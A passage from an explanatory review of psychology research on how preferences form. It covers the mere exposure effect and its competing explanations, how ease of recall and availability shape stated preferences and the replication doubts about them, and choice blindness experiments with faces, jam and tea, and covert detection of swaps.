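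The account also implies that new things start out slightly negative. In *Novel Stimuli are Negative Stimuli*, 48 people repeatedly saw faces with happy, neutral or negative expressions and judged the expressions. They then rated some of the same faces, now all with neutral expressions, along with new faces. They liked the previously happy faces best and the previously neutral ones next. They rated the previously negative faces about the same as the new ones, and the researchers concluded that exposure works by reducing negative feeling. But the same pattern would appear if people felt neutral about new faces, exposure made faces more likable, and a negative expression cancelled the gain.

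Bodily measurements could in principle detect the fear directly. The 2014 study found that cardiovascular changes during exposure predicted the later effect in people who were unaware of it. This suggests that people respond emotionally during exposure, but the response need not be fear, because other accounts also predict an emotional response.

### Less uncertainty

A related explanation is that people dislike not knowing what something is, and repetition reduces that uncertainty. Unlike Zajonc's account, this explanation doesn't require fear. Lee (2001), in *The Mere Exposure Effect*, measured uncertainty in three ways: prior exposure, a feeling of familiarity, and confidence. All three led to greater liking, as the explanation predicts.

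These results do not favour this explanation over the others, since something that is easy to perceive will probably also feel familiar and make people confident. Lee's second experiment is more informative. After many exposures, people corrected their other judgements about the items, apparently because they realised that repetition had influenced them, but did not correct their liking. Lee concluded that people may mistake the effects of repetition for something else when they make cognitive judgements, but probably not when they say what they like.

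### Easier to perceive

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives or understands something. Repetition increases it, so people recognise repeated items faster and judge them to be clearer. If people like repeated things because repetition makes them easier to perceive, anything else that makes a thing easier to perceive should also make people like it more, even if they see it only once.

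Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz tested this prediction in three experiments with 109 people in *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (1998). In the first, people saw slightly blurred drawings of everyday objects, such as a desk or a bird. Just before each drawing, an faint outline appeared too briefly for them to notice. People recognised the object faster and found the drawing prettier when the outline matched the drawing than when it belonged to something else. In the other two experiments, people preferred shapes that stood out more sharply from their background and shapes that stayed on the screen longer.

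Ease of understanding has a similar effect. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) describes experiments by Winkielman and Fazendeiro in which people saw a word before each picture. People liked a picture of a dog more after the word "dog" than after an unrelated word, and they liked a picture of a lock somewhat more after the related word "key". The words still had this effect when people had studied them in a list beforehand.

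These experiments show that ease can cause liking, but not that repetition works by increasing ease. A better test is to repeat something while preventing it from becoming easier. Topolinski and colleagues tried this in a cinema, on the theory that people silently practise saying a brand name when they see it. During advertisements for unfamiliar products, some people ate popcorn, which kept their mouths busy, and others held a sugar cube in their mouths. A week later, the sugar-cube group preferred the advertised products to new ones, but the popcorn group did not. The result supports the fluency explanation, although eating popcorn may also have distracted people from the advertisements.

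### Is the ease itself pleasant?

Psychologists who accept that fluency matters disagree about how it leads to liking. Reber and colleagues think that processing something easily feels good, perhaps because it is a sign that a person is making progress in recognising the thing or has the knowledge to deal with it. Ease may also be a sign that the thing is familiar and so probably harmless, which brings their view close to Zajonc's.

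Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino think that repetition makes an octagon easier to perceive, and that this ease is neutral but people misread it. On their account, people notice the ease without knowing where it came from, so they explain it by whatever the experimenter has asked about. If they are asked how much they like the octagon, they conclude that they must like it. If they remember seeing it before, they have a better explanation for the ease and allow for it in their answer.

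The two explanations differ on whether people who report liking a familiar thing more also feel better when they look at it. They do feel better if ease is itself pleasant. But if people are misreading a neutral experience as liking, their report changes first, and they may never have had any extra feeling.

The misreading account makes two unusual predictions. The first is that repetition should raise any judgement people make about a thing, including how much they dislike it. Seamon, McKenna and Binder found that repetition increased ratings of liking but not of disliking. The psychologist George Mandler, who had found the same thing, argued that the result was inconclusive, because people asked how much they dislike something may judge how much they like it and then reverse the answer.

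In *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face* (2001), Winkielman and Cacioppo addressed this objection by measuring tiny movements in people's facial muscles. The cheek muscle that produces smiles becomes more active when people feel something positive, and a brow muscle does when they feel something negative. In the first experiment, 16 students saw drawings after matching or mismatching outlines. Half rated only their positive reactions, from 1 to 4, and half rated only their negative ones. Drawings that followed matching outlines were easier to process and got higher positive ratings (2.46 against 2.19) but no higher negative ratings. In a second experiment, 22 students saw drawings for between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds, and both liking and cheek activity increased with viewing time. The brow muscle did not respond in either experiment.

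The cheek response came within about two seconds after the drawing disappeared, well before the students gave their ratings, so it was probably not a by-product of deciding how to answer. But the samples were small, and in the first experiment the response appeared only in the eight students who were paying attention to their positive reactions. If the feeling were automatic, the other students should have shown the response too.

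Winkielman and Fazendeiro tested the two accounts without measuring muscles. They repeated their experiment with words and pictures while playing odd, slow music. They told some participants that the music might affect how easily things came to mind, and others that it might affect their feelings. If people base their liking on the ease itself, blaming the music for the ease should remove the effect. The effect remained, but it disappeared when participants could blame the music for their feelings, which suggests that they were relying on a feeling that the ease had produced. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia compared the two accounts using repeated exposure, in a study of banner advertisements, and also found support for the feeling account.

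The misreading account also predicts a larger effect when people don't know they have seen something before. Bornstein and D'Agostino compared images flashed for 5 milliseconds with images shown for 500, and the brief ones produced a larger effect. But Murphy, Monahan and Zajonc found in 1995 that exposure length made no difference. Even a reliable difference would not prove the account correct, because people may also get bored less quickly by images they cannot see.

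### Learning and boredom

Unlike these explanations, Berlyne's two-factor account gives an obvious reason for liking to fall after many exposures. In this account, people learn about a thing, which makes them like it more, and at the same time grow tired of it, which makes them like it less. Learning has most of its effect early, while boredom builds up as the repetitions continue.

A simple way to see how this produces an inverted U is to subtract a constant cost of boredom, *c*, for each exposure from Zajonc's curve:

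liking = *a* + *b* ln(*n* + 1) − *cn*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. One more exposure then adds about *b*/(*n* + 1) through learning and takes away *c* through boredom. Liking peaks when these are equal, at *n* = *b*/*c* − 1. If *b* is 15 times *c*, for example, the peak comes at 14 exposures, and liking is back where it started after about 62. If boredom builds up half as fast, the peak moves to 29.

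Anything that slows boredom should therefore delay the fall in liking. This fits the finding that people who listened closely to realistic music eventually liked it less, while people who heard it incidentally did not. If boredom fades faster than learning does, it also fits Bornstein's finding that the effect of exposure is stronger when people rate things after a delay.

The account is hard to test because it can fit almost any curve. Researchers can attribute a rise in liking to learning and a fall to boredom, so a proper test has to measure boredom separately. The account also doesn't explain why learning should be pleasant, and it does not easily explain Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's octagon results unless people can learn about a shape without being able to recognise it.

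### Mood, and things people have never seen

If repetition makes people feel better, the feeling might affect more than the repeated item. Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc tested this in *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (2000) with 74 students who couldn't read Chinese. Every student saw 25 flashes of Chinese characters, each lasting 5 milliseconds and followed by a pattern of dots. Some students saw 25 different characters, and others saw five characters five times each. The students who saw repetitions were in a better mood afterwards, averaging 3.67 on a scale from sad (1) to happy (5), compared with 3.21 for the others. Because everyone saw flashes, this experiment can't show whether repetition improved people's mood or constant novelty made it worse.

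In a second experiment, 205 students saw flashes of either characters or polygons, again with or without repetition, except for one group that saw no flashes. All of them then rated 15 items from 1 to 5. For students who had seen flashes, five of the items had appeared in the flashes, five were new but of the same kind, and five were of the other kind, such as polygons for someone who had seen characters. Students who had seen repetitions gave higher ratings to all three kinds of item.

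Monahan and colleagues argue that fluency cannot fully explain why familiarity turns into liking. Seeing a Chinese character five times may make similar characters easier to perceive, but it shouldn't make a polygon easier to perceive. They think repetition relaxes people, and the resulting good mood makes them rate whatever they look at next more highly. Reber and colleagues cite the same experiments in support of fluency, since the pleasant feeling of perceiving something easily could also improve someone's mood. But the second experiment did not measure mood, so the link between mood and the higher ratings is an inference.

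This result is also in tension with the one from 1980. Monahan and colleagues' students did not rate old items significantly higher than new items of the same kind, but people in Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's experiment preferred old octagons to new ones. If liking spread completely to similar items, they would have liked both equally. Some spread is likely, since Gordon and Holyoak found in 1983 that exposure also raises liking for similar items, but probably only part of the effect spreads.

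In *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions*, Molet, Craddock and colleagues ran four experiments in which they put people in a good or bad mood before or after the exposures, and checked that this had worked. People preferred the repeated items in every experiment, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that mood did not affect the size of the preference. An earlier paper, *Happiness cools the warm glow of familiarity* (2010), had reported that mood does affect it. One would expect this from Zajonc's account, because a happy person already feels safe and has less to gain from something familiar.

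Molet and colleagues' results don't contradict Monahan and colleagues'. A good mood that raises all ratings equally leaves the gap between old and new items unchanged. But this also means that mood cannot explain why people prefer the particular items they have seen before.

### How the accounts compare

| Account | Inverted U | Effect without recognition | Spread to similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
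| Fading wariness | Explains the rise but not the fall | Expected, since the fear is a reflex | Expected if people treat similar things as safe too |
| Less uncertainty | Explains the rise but not the fall | Possible if uncertainty can fall unconsciously | Expected if one item tells people about others |
| Pleasant ease | Explains the fall only if people discount the ease or get bored | Expected | Expected; unrelated items need a change of mood |
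| Ease misread as liking | Explains a fall as people recognise the source of the ease | Expected, and should be strongest here | Expected; unrelated items are hard to explain |
| Learning and boredom | Explains both the rise and the fall | Possible if people can learn unconsciously | Expected if people learn about the whole category |

The best-supported explanation for the rise in liking is that repetition makes things easier to perceive, and that this ease is mildly pleasant. Researchers have changed liking by changing ease without repetition, and the experiment with music counts against the idea that the ease is neutral and people merely mistake it for liking. Explaining the fall in liking also requires boredom. Boredom seems to explain the fall better than the idea that people discount the ease once they realise where it comes from. Lee's participants did not correct their liking in this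 way, and discounting should only return liking to its starting point, whereas boredom can push it lower, as when people come to hate a song they keep hearing on the radio.

The evidence does not settle whether people come to like familiar things because they are pleasantly easy to perceive or because wariness of them fades. Both accounts predict that people can feel good about something without recognising it, and both may be right, since familiar things may be pleasant to perceive partly because they have proved harmless. The facial measurements slightly favour ease, because the smiling muscle responded and the frowning muscle did not, but in those experiments the researchers varied how easy the drawings were to see and never repeated them. Neither account has a well-tested explanation for why liking spreads to unrelated items, and the evidence for that spread comes mainly from Monahan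 and colleagues' second experiment.

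## How does ease of recall change what people say they prefer?

Availability is how easily something comes to mind when it is absent, which differs from how easily someone perceives a familiar drawing in front of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people use this ease of recall to judge how common or likely something is. To estimate the local divorce rate, for example, someone may try to think of divorced acquaintances and judge by how easily they come to mind. This usually works because people recall common things more easily than rare ones, but it can mislead them when something other than frequency makes a thing easy to recall.

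Fame can make names easier to recall and seem more numerous. Tversky and Kahneman played people recorded lists of 39 names each. In each list, 19 names belonged to famous people of one sex, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 to less famous people of the other, such as William Fulbright. Of 99 listeners who judged whether their list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down the names they remembered, averaging 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

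Participants in this experiment did not say whether they liked Elizabeth Taylor. Availability began as a theory of how people judge frequency, so using it to explain preferences requires a further step. People might take difficulty in thinking of reasons as a sign that few good reasons exist. They might also choose only among the options they happen to think of, or base their answer on whatever the question brings to mind.

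### Six examples or twelve

The listeners may have noticed that famous names came to mind easily, or they may have remembered more of them and counted. The second explanation would be unremarkable, since any judgement depends on what a person can remember. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated these explanations with a task in which people who recalled more found recall harder.

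In one experiment, 40 women at a German university described 6 or 12 occasions when they had behaved either assertively or unassertively, then rated their own assertiveness. In pretests, most people had easily found eight or nine examples but struggled to find more than ten. Women who described 12 assertive occasions rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six, although the result fell just short of statistical significance. If they had gone by the content of their memories, more examples should have made them feel more assertive. A second experiment with 158 students found the same pattern, and that result was significant.

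In the third experiment, 78 women recalled examples while listening to meditation music. The researchers told some that the music helped people remember assertive behaviour and others that it helped them remember unassertive behaviour. This gave some women another explanation for how easy or hard the task felt. A woman struggling to find her twelfth assertive act, for example, could blame music that supposedly brought unassertive acts to mind. These were the average self-ratings, with higher numbers meaning more assertive:

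| | 6 assertive acts | 12 assertive acts | 6 unassertive acts | 12 unassertive acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (scale of 1–10) | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Experiment 2 (1–9) | 5.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Experiment 3, music did not explain the feeling (1–9) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Experiment 3, music explained the feeling (1–9) | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 4.0 |

When the women could attribute the difficulty to the music, the pattern reversed, and 12 examples had more effect than six. This suggests that people in the other conditions were using the feeling of difficulty as evidence. They also don't seem to have padded the longer lists with weak examples. Two judges rated the last two examples given by some participants in the second experiment, and those from lists of 12 were at least as extreme as those from lists of six.

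The evidence is still limited. The first and third experiments had only about ten people in each condition. In the third, people did not find 12 examples significantly harder to recall than six. In the second, researchers told participants that other people had found the task easy or hard. This should have changed how much weight participants gave to their own difficulty, but it had no significant effect.

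### Reasons to choose a BMW

*There Are Many Reasons to Drive a BMW* (Wänke, Bohner and Jurkowitsch, 1997) extended the same idea from assertiveness, which is a trait, to preferences about cars. It describes an earlier study in which people listed either three or seven reasons for using public transport. Those who had to list seven were less favourable towards it afterwards than those who had to list three. But people who only read the lists were more persuaded by seven reasons, because they got the extra arguments without the effort of finding them.

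In the car experiment, 160 male business students saw five advertisements for ten seconds each. The third was headed "BMW or Mercedes?" and told them there were many reasons to choose a BMW, or many reasons not to, and asked whether they could name one, or ten. They then rated both brands and marked their preference on a scale that ran from −3 (Mercedes) to 3 (BMW). The researchers expected everyone to look for a single reason at least, but 97 of the 160 said they had not tried to think of any. Their preferences moved anyway:

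| The advertisement asked for | Preference of those who tried | Preference of those who did not try |
|---|---|---|
| One reason to choose a BMW | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ten reasons to choose a BMW | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| One reason not to choose a BMW | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Ten reasons not to choose a BMW | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Students who saw a request for ten reasons against BMW liked the brand better than those who saw a request for ten reasons in its favour. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that people can estimate how hard it would be to recall something without trying to recall it, much as they can see that a puzzle is difficult without solving it. The preferences of students who did not try to list reasons fit this suggestion. However, the students chose whether to try, and only eight tried to find ten reasons against BMW, so the experiment is a weak test of whether imagined difficulty affects preferences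 as much as real difficulty does.

Students may also have reacted to the slogan itself and not to the difficulty of thinking of reasons. A challenge to name ten faults might come across as a confident joke by BMW. Wänke and colleagues had 40 other people judge the advertisements, ten for each. The four groups liked the advertisements about equally and did not differ in which company they thought was behind them, but a check this small could have missed a fair-sized difference. Wording does seem to matter. Kellogg Insight's *How Many Reasons Do You Need to Like BMWs?* describes follow-up research suggesting that a friendlier request makes even ten reasons seem easy to find, so that asking for more reasons can work better than asking for fewer.

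The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. The number of reasons and their direction together affected preference with a calculated *d* of about 1, which is very large for a ten-second advertisement about two brands that German business students already knew.

### Does the effect hold up?

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 263 studies that asked people to recall either a few or many examples. The average correlation was 0.253, or a *d* of about 0.52, in cases where researchers expected the usual ease-of-retrieval effect and people judged the thing they had recalled. Two methods of correcting for unpublished studies that found no effect lowered the correlation to 0.159 and 0.193, or a *d* of between 0.3 and 0.4.

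They also tested whether the feeling of ease was responsible. Many studies had asked people how easy the task felt, so the total effect could be split into two parts:

total effect = (*a* × *b*) + *c*′,

where *a* is the effect of the number of examples on felt ease, *b* is the effect of felt ease on the judgement, and *c*′ is whatever the number of examples does by some other route. The part that ran through ease averaged 0.114 and the rest 0.105. Felt ease therefore accounts for about half of the effect, and under other reasonable assumptions about measurement error for nearer a third. One candidate for the rest is that people who have to find many examples also think of more counterexamples. Another is that people who find the task easy become more confident in what they have recalled.

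The correction for unpublished failures is where critics disagree most. Small studies reach statistical significance only if they happen to find a large effect, so if journals mostly print significant results, the published small studies will show larger effects than the big ones. Analysts can fit a line,

observed effect = *a* + *b* × (standard error),

and read off *a*, the effect that a study with no sampling error should find. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critical blog post, repeats this analysis with Weingarten and Hutchinson's data but gives large studies more weight. The estimate then drops to 0.006, which is practically nothing. Seven data points with fewer than ten people each had helped to hold it up. Six of these came from a single dissertation with 198 children, whose results the author had reported separately by age and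 topic.

The post also analyses 128 published tests, including newer ones. Of these, 83% were significant, but the spread of their results suggests that only about 8% would have been significant if researchers had published every test they ran. However, fitting a line in this way tends to underestimate real effects, and the reweighted result depends heavily on a few very large samples.

Large new experiments are better evidence than any correction. In *Moderation of Classic Social Psychological Effects by Demographics* (2019), Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues repeated classic experiments with American adults instead of students. According to Replication Index, they ran 12 experiments in a nationally representative sample, and only the assertiveness experiment, with 1,323 participants, failed to replicate. Groncki and colleagues also failed to replicate it in a preregistered experiment in 2021.

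There is good reason to doubt that recalling 12 examples changes how assertive people think they are, but ease of recall may still affect some preferences. Most people have a settled view of their own personality, but they may have none about a shop's prices or the value of a holiday they have just read about. Replication Index lists experiments on these two topics among the few with strong results. Weingarten and Hutchinson found much smaller effects among people with firm attitudes or expertise, and also smaller effects when people recalled things about themselves, though they had predicted the reverse for self-related recall. These findings would make sense if ease mattered mainly when people are forming a preference and have little else to go on. But that explanation came after the results, and nobody has yet confirmed it with an experiment as large as the one that failed.

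### Choosing what comes to mind

Ease of recall can also change what people choose without them inferring anything from that ease. Someone deciding where to have lunch has to think of a restaurant before they can choose it. In 1990, the marketing researcher Prakash Nedungadi tested this by prompting people with the name of a brand before they made a choice from memory. The prompt made them more likely to think of the brand and to choose it, but their rating of it did not change.

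This can happen because the chance of choosing an option from memory is a product of two things:

P(choose) = P(think of it) × P(choose it, having thought of it).

Suppose a woman prefers one noodle bar to every other restaurant nearby but thinks of it on only 40% of lunchtimes, so she eats there 40% of the time. If a sign on her way to work reminds her of it on 80% of lunchtimes, she will eat there 80% of the time, without liking it any more or ranking the restaurants differently.

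If the woman chose from a complete list of restaurants, the sign should make little difference, because the list would remind her of every option. The list of answers in the survey about preparing children for life probably worked the same way. However, people don't always choose the same thing from a list as they would without one. The woman's tastes are the same in both situations, but only her choice from the list shows what she would pick if she considered every restaurant.

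### Questions that bring reasons to mind

To say how much they like something, people have to recall reasons as well as options, and the question influences which reasons they recall. In 1992, the political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people hold many partly conflicting considerations about a political issue, and that they answer an interviewer's question from the few on their minds at that moment.

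If people answer from whichever considerations come to mind, their answers could be unstable. Suppose a man has six considerations in favour of a policy and four against. Each time someone asks his opinion, three of the ten come to mind at random and he goes with the majority. He will oppose the policy one time in three. If two interviewers ask him a month apart, there is a 44% chance that he will give them opposite answers, even though his beliefs haven't changed. An earlier question that reminds him of the policy's drawbacks would make him more likely to oppose it.

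The order in which reasons come to mind may matter too. In a common experiment, people who have just received a mug ask for at least twice as much money to give it up as other people would accept instead of a mug. Economists usually explain this by saying that losses hurt more than equal gains please. In 2007, Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a memory-based explanation called query theory. In this theory, people value the mug by asking themselves a series of questions, and they answer the first most fully because recalling one set of reasons makes it harder to recall the opposite set. Owners start with reasons to keep the mug, and the others start with reasons to prefer the money. When the researchers changed the order in which people listed their reasons, the gap between the two groups could disappear. They could also produce a similar gap among people who did not own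 a mug. In query theory, the value people give the mug depends on which reasons they recall, and they don't have to notice whether recall is easy or hard, as they do in Schwarz and colleagues' account.

Answering a question may change what people do later. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein compared households that had answered a survey question about whether they intended to buy a car with households that had not. Over the following months, the first group bought cars at a rate roughly a third higher, a result known as the mere-measurement effect. But among people with little intention to buy, repeated questions made a purchase less likely. Both effects were weaker in people who already had experience with the product.

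Two teams pooled later research in 2016, covering many behaviours besides shopping, and found modest effects. Chantelle Wood and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.24, and Sarah Wilding and colleagues found 0.14. A *d* of 0.14 means that a person who had answered the question would do more of the behaviour than one who had not about 54 times in 100. Availability is one explanation, since the question may make an existing attitude easier to recall when the person next passes a car showroom. But people may also want to act consistently with what they told the interviewer, or may form a plan for the first time while answering. In all three cases, the question could change what people do without making them like cars any more than before.

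### How availability differs from mere exposure

Mere exposure seems able to raise liking even when people cannot recognise what they have seen. Availability, by contrast, depends on what people can recall, or expect to be able to recall. It can also either raise or lower liking. An unflattering story about a brand may be very easy to remember, and will then count against it. Weingarten and Hutchinson therefore separate ease of recall from processing fluency.

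Repetition usually makes things easier both to process and to recall, so someone who hears a brand name every day will read it more easily on a label and think of it sooner when they need the product. Tversky and Kahneman call the strengthening of associations by repetition perhaps the oldest known law of memory. They describe availability as the same law in reverse, with people inferring from a strong association that they have encountered something often. A shopper may therefore take a familiar name for an established brand, and her opinion of it could then rise even if repetition hadn't made her feel any warmer toward it.

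Experimenters can partly separate liking from ease of recall by controlling what people have to remember. In Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc's experiment with octagons, people could see both shapes when they chose, so nobody could favour the old one just because it was the only one they thought of. The women who picked between two boxes of stockings could also see both options, though a familiar name might still have brought more reasons to mind. In Nedungadi's experiment, by contrast, people chose from memory and their ratings did not change. An advertiser who sees sales rise after a month of repeated advertisements can't control what customers have to remember, and would have to collect ratings as well as sales to find out whether they like the product more or just remember it.

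## Do people notice when they are shown a choice they did not make?

Repeated exposure and ease of recall influence people before they say what they like. People can also be told their preferences afterwards, when someone gives them false information about an answer they have already given. This probably influences them only if they accept the information, and most people would expect to notice if a stranger handed them a photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had picked it. Choice blindness is the failure to report that the chosen item has been swapped for another. The definition refers to reporting because experimenters can't directly observe what people notice, and critics have suspected since 2006 that some people notice the swap but say nothing.

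### The card trick

In Johansson and colleagues' 2005 experiment, people explained why they had picked a face they had actually turned down. *Choice Blindness*, an overview by the Lund University group that developed the method, describes how the experimenter switched the photographs. He hid a card showing the other face behind the photograph on view, then covered that photograph with his sleeve as he slid the hidden card across the table.

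Each participant had three of these manipulated trials, mixed in with ordinary trials in which the experimenter handed over the photograph they had chosen. According to Lumen Learning's textbook *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, some people had two seconds to look at the faces, some had five, and others had as long as they wanted. Looking longer seems to have helped people notice the switch.

Researchers distinguish concurrent detection, when someone reports the swap as it happens, from retrospective detection, when they report it only when asked later. Johansson and colleagues' participants reported about 13% of the swaps concurrently. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) reports that they detected no more than 26% when every form of detection is counted. Afterwards, many people who had missed the swaps said they would notice if someone tried this on them. *The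 neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024) calls this "choice blindness blindness".

### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson and colleagues compared the explanations people gave for swapped faces with those they gave for faces they had chosen, and found no substantial differences in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations were. When explaining a swapped face, people often described the face they had been handed instead of the one they had chosen. In 2006, the group compared word frequencies in the two sets of explanations and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for estimating how similar texts are in meaning. They again found very few differences.

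The Lund researchers think this also casts doubt on people's explanations of their real choices. If people can explain a choice they never made as convincingly as a real one, they may be making up their reasons in both cases. But people holding a photograph will talk about the face in it, and true and invented reasons can both mention a nice smile. The comparison shows that researchers can't tell from the wording whether a reason is true, but it doesn't show how many ordinary reasons are false. It also doesn't show that people were sincere, because someone who noticed the swap and played along would describe the same photograph.

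Some people seem to accept a swapped option while still describing what they originally wanted. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, 100 people made financial choices and detected at most 37.2% of the swaps. When people missed a swap, 62% of their explanations stuck to their initial preferences and only 20% implied a significant change.

### Jam and tea

Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and people may process them unusually, so Hall and colleagues also tested tastes and smells. They set up a stand in a Swedish supermarket, posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, and recruited 180 shoppers aged 16 to 80. Each shopper compared two jams and two teas, all unlabelled. The researchers promised half the shoppers a free jar or packet of whichever they chose.

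The swap relied on jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so that each jar held both jams. A shopper tasted a spoonful from the first jar and rated it. While one experimenter talked to the shopper, the other closed the jar and turned it upside down. The same steps were repeated with the second jar. When the shopper chose a favourite and tasted it again, the top of that jar held the other jam. The tea trials worked the same way, except that shoppers smelled the tea instead of tasting it. Each shopper had one swap, in either the jam or the tea.

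| How shoppers detected the swap | Jam | Tea |
|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong at once | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Said at the end that they had noticed | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Said the sample seemed different, such as stronger or sweeter | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Total | About 33% | About 32% |

Hall and colleagues counted a swap as detected even if shoppers noticed only a change in taste or smell and didn't realise that they had a different product. Shoppers still detected fewer than half of the swaps between the most dissimilar pairs, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango tea and tea that smelled of aniseed.

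The shoppers could evidently tell the samples apart, rating the ease of doing so at 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. These ratings did not differ significantly between people who had missed a swap and people who had tasted or smelled the right product, although the difference for tea was close to significant. Both groups were also about equally confident in their choices.

The promise of a gift had no effect on detection for jam and appeared to lower it for tea, from 46.3% to 19.6%, even though it should have made people more careful. Hall and colleagues suggest that some shoppers who weren't getting a gift may have claimed to notice swaps they had missed. They also mention that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, in which case some shoppers in the gift group may have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness.

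### The wrong face on a screen

Computers remove the need for sleight of hand. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people chose between faces in 38 pairs. Each pair appeared for three seconds before pictures of card backs covered the faces, and participants moved the mouse cursor to the card hiding the face they preferred. The computer then showed them a face in that position. They either chose the facial feature that had mattered most to them or pressed a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face".

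The researchers sometimes swapped the faces while they were hidden. On other trials, they forced the cursor towards the wrong card and then showed either the face behind it or the face the participant had wanted.

| What the computer did | Face shown | How often people rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | The one they chose | 1.6% |
| Swapped the faces | The other one | 23% |
| Forced the cursor to the wrong card | The other one | 73% |
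| Forced the cursor to the wrong card and swapped the faces | The one they chose | 59% |

People therefore accepted the wrong face 77% of the time when their own movement had gone as planned. More surprisingly, the last row shows that when the cursor had gone to the wrong place, people usually rejected the face they had wanted, and were very confident in doing so. Someone who clearly remembered the face would have been pleased to see it. It looks as if people often decided which face they had chosen by remembering where they had tried to point. This would also help the card trick work, because the wrong photograph seems to come from the right place.

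### What helps people notice

Vogel's review covers about 60 studies of choice blindness. People notice more swaps when the options differ more, and when they have a stronger preference, are more confident or know the options better. They notice fewer when more time passes between the choice and the swap. In the financial experiment, how long people took, how much they knew about finance and how complex the decision was all helped predict whether they noticed.

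Differences between people have less effect on whether they notice a swap. Vogel found no consistent link between detection and the main personality traits or working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. People who score higher on critical thinking and people who practise meditation detect more swaps.

Some unreported swaps probably involve options that people barely distinguished or didn't care about. But Vogel notes that people are usually very consistent when they face the same pair again without a swap, so most choices can't be random. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain all the unreported swaps either, because people's recognition memory after one such task was 84% accurate.

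### Do people notice and say nothing?

The most serious objection to choice blindness is that participants may notice a swap without reporting it at the time, which is called covert detection. Experimenters usually don't ask participants to look out for swaps or report them, since that would give away the trick. To report one, a participant has to interrupt the task and suggest that either they or the researcher made a mistake. They may instead decide that they pressed the wrong key, assume that the wrong picture is part of the experiment, not care enough to complain, or be reluctant to accuse someone of cheating. Researchers could then learn little from a low reporting rate about how often people notice swaps.

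Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this in two computer experiments. In the first, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. On eight of the 30 trials, they then saw the photograph they had not picked, and on eight others they saw the one they had. Each time, they looked at it for five seconds and then explained their choice aloud. In the second experiment, 23 people chose the more attractive of two women's faces in black and white.

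At the end, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special. They then explained the trick, showed participants all the pairs again and asked them to identify the swapped ones.

| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at once | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Unreported swaps identified afterwards | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Reported swaps identified afterwards | 86.5% | 52.7% |
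| Ordinary trials mistaken for swaps | 3.3% | 8.7% |

With photographs, people later identified the swaps they had not reported almost as well as the ones they had. Ten participants never reported a swap during the experiment, but they later picked out an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture they were shown. These people knew they had chosen something else, so their explanations were not confabulation, which is sincere, though they would look like it to an experimenter. One participant was visibly surprised by the first two swaps, saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", but then explained the choice anyway.

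The faces give a less clear result. People later identified only 29.4% of the swaps they hadn't reported, but they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps that they had reported and must therefore have noticed. The memory test thus misses some covert detection. A rough correction is possible. Let *n* be the share of unreported swaps that people noticed, *h* the chance that they later identify a swap they noticed, and *f* the chance that they pick a pair where they noticed nothing. Then

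share identified = *nh* + (1 − *n*)*f*, so *n* = (share identified − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

If *h* is taken from the swaps people reported and *f* from the ordinary trials, *n* is about 0.96 for photographs and 0.47 for faces. By these estimates, people noticed nearly all of the swapped photographs but completely missed about a fifth of the swapped faces. The calculation assumes that people remember a swap equally well whether or not they mentioned it. If mentioning a swap aloud helps people remember it, the true *n* is higher.

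Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Pupils widened more on trials with a swap than on ordinary ones, including when people did not report the swap. Pupil responses to reported and unreported swaps did not differ significantly, and the researchers could not tell from someone's pupils whether they would report a swap.

### How strong is the evidence for covert detection?

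People identified the swaps after the researchers had explained the trick, which could make *n* too high. Someone who had noticed nothing could see that they preferred the picture on the left, remember talking about the one on the right, and work out that the pictures must have been swapped. But 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the swaps before the explanation, when the researchers had asked only whether anything was special. With faces, 11 of the 20 people who answered did the same. Many participants had therefore noticed at least some swaps, though their answers don't show which ones or when.

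Eight swaps in 30 trials is also a lot. Johansson and colleagues used three and Hall and colleagues used one, partly because people become suspicious as swaps accumulate. In the photograph experiment, only ten of the 41 participants reported the first swap at once, while 31 identified it at the end. Some of the additional 21 may have noticed it and stayed quiet, while others may have accepted it at first and reinterpreted it after seeing several more.

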